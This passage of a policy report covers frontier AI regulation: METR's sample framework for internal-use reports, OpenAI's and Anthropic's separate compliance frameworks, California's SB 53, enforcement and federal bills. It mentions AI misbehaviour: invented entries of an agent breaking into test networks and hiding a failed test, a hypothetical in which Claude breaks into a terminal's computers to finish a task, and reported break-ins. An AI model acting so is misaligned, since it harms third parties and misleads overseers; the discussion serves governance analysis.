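METR's sample framework helps to show what this could look like in practice. METR wrote it from the perspective of an imaginary developer and marked which passages come from the EU Code, which come from SB 53 and which are additions. It includes a place for internal-use reports. The table applies some of its categories to an internal coding agent, with invented results:

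| Part of the report | What METR's sample considers | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Hacking, AI research, self-replication, deception | The agent broke into 12 of 40 test networks |
| Tendencies | Deceiving people, resisting changes to its goals, colluding with other AI systems | It hid a failed test in 3 of 1,000 tasks |
| Setting | Tools, number of users, weak oversight, poor security | It can edit training code, and 2,000 staff use it |
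| Safeguards | Measures required for the model's level of risk | A person approves each change to training code |
| Decision | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Approved for coding, but not for security systems |

A regulator would learn the most about internal use from the third row, because the same agent is much more dangerous if it can edit training code than if it can only suggest changes.

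METR's sample also addresses the problem of continuous change. Its imaginary company runs quick, possibly automated tests after each doubling of effective compute and each phase of post-training. It also runs them before giving a model to new teams, connecting it to new tools, or using it for significant internal operations. Under these rules, the model from the earlier example would have had to pass several tests in February. METR doesn't present the sample as its own recommendation or as enough to make the risks acceptable, but a company could adopt these triggers today.

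The sample is weaker on security. It follows the EU Code in exempting a model from strong weight protections if a more capable model is available for anyone to download. As open models improve, a company could protect fewer of its own.

### Why do companies now keep two documents?

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework, a compliance framework that explains how the company meets its legal duties. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and that the new document applies the relevant parts to particular laws. The Frontier Governance Framework is OpenAI's official framework in California and a public summary of the one it needs under the EU Code.

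OpenAI gives two reasons for keeping its Preparedness Framework separate from its legal compliance. The framework can define catastrophic risk differently from the law, and it doesn't depend on legal compute thresholds. An American company in the group is responsible for compliance in California, while OpenAI Ireland, whose own board oversees the risks, is responsible in the EU.

Anthropic has made a similar choice. It describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and uses "catastrophic risk" in the ordinary sense. It addresses legal definitions, such as the one in SB 53, in separate compliance frameworks.

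In a hypothetical case, a shipping company asks Claude to reorganise a port's schedules overnight. Working unsupervised, Claude breaks into a neighbouring terminal's computers to get the data it needs. Refrigeration fails, and the terminal loses $2 billion in cargo and records.

A foreseeable risk of this kind would fall under SB 53, because the damage exceeds $1 billion and the model carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Anthropic would therefore have to address it in its compliance framework. The Responsible Scaling Policy would not cover it, because the policy has no threshold for cyberattacks and losing a terminal's cargo would not threaten humanity or destabilise global systems.

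Small changes to the case could take it outside California's definition. If the $2 billion were a fall in the terminal owner's share price, it wouldn't count, because SB 53 excludes losses in the value of equity. If a criminal had directed Claude at every step, the attack probably wouldn't count either, because a person was supervising Claude. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers hackers who use a model as a tool, but only when the damage is far greater.

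Keeping two documents lets a company promise more than the law requires and revise its legal text when the law changes. But the stricter promise may be in the document with less legal force. California can fine a company for not following "its own frontier AI framework", which for OpenAI is the Frontier Governance Framework. The Preparedness Framework still has some legal force, because the law prohibits materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. A company has a defence if it made such a statement reasonably and in good faith.

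### Enforcement and Congress

SB 53 is the only one of the three state laws already in force. Only California's attorney general can sue for its fines, but employees it protects as whistleblowers can sue a company that retaliates against them. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is very small for companies of this size, so the publicity may matter more to them. New York and Illinois will be able to seek up to $3 million for repeated violations. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that only the state's attorney general can enforce the Illinois law.

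The most important case so far is California's November lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The state claims that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate, which is broader than claiming that OpenAI broke its own framework. The narrower claim could be hard to prove because the framework doesn't firmly promise any risk assessment during development.

Congress has not passed a comparable law. Kwon and Casper examined the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would let the Energy Department demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. But its ban on deploying a model without complying applies only when the model leaves the developer's custody, so a company could ignore the request and keep using the model internally. Members of Congress have since proposed other frontier AI bills, but none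 had become law by early December 2026. A federal law could also replace the state rules, since SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

### Would broad duties slow down safety research?

The argument against covering more research is that the same work can be an experiment, a test and ordinary use at once. Kwon and Casper acknowledge that badly drawn rules could burden legitimate research and discourage useful experiments. Safety work is especially at risk because researchers often need a model that answers every request, or one they have trained to deceive. Researchers who had to write a full risk report before each of fifty small training runs would probably do fewer runs. A large company could afford the extra staff more easily than a small one.

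Kwon and Casper reply that companies already apply safety and security measures to the models they sell, and could apply the same measures to comparable models they use themselves. That works well for an engineer's coding assistant, but less well for a test that requires weaker safeguards, where the company needs substitutes such as isolation and monitoring.

The July break-in happened during such a test, so exempting all evaluations would leave out some of the riskiest work. The law could require monitoring and logs whenever a highly capable model can run code or use tools, and the full report only for a large increase in its abilities or access, without requiring approval for every experiment. This would add almost no work for a researcher studying deception in a small, isolated model. A team running a thousand agents with weakened safeguards would have to monitor them, which OpenAI now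 does anyway.
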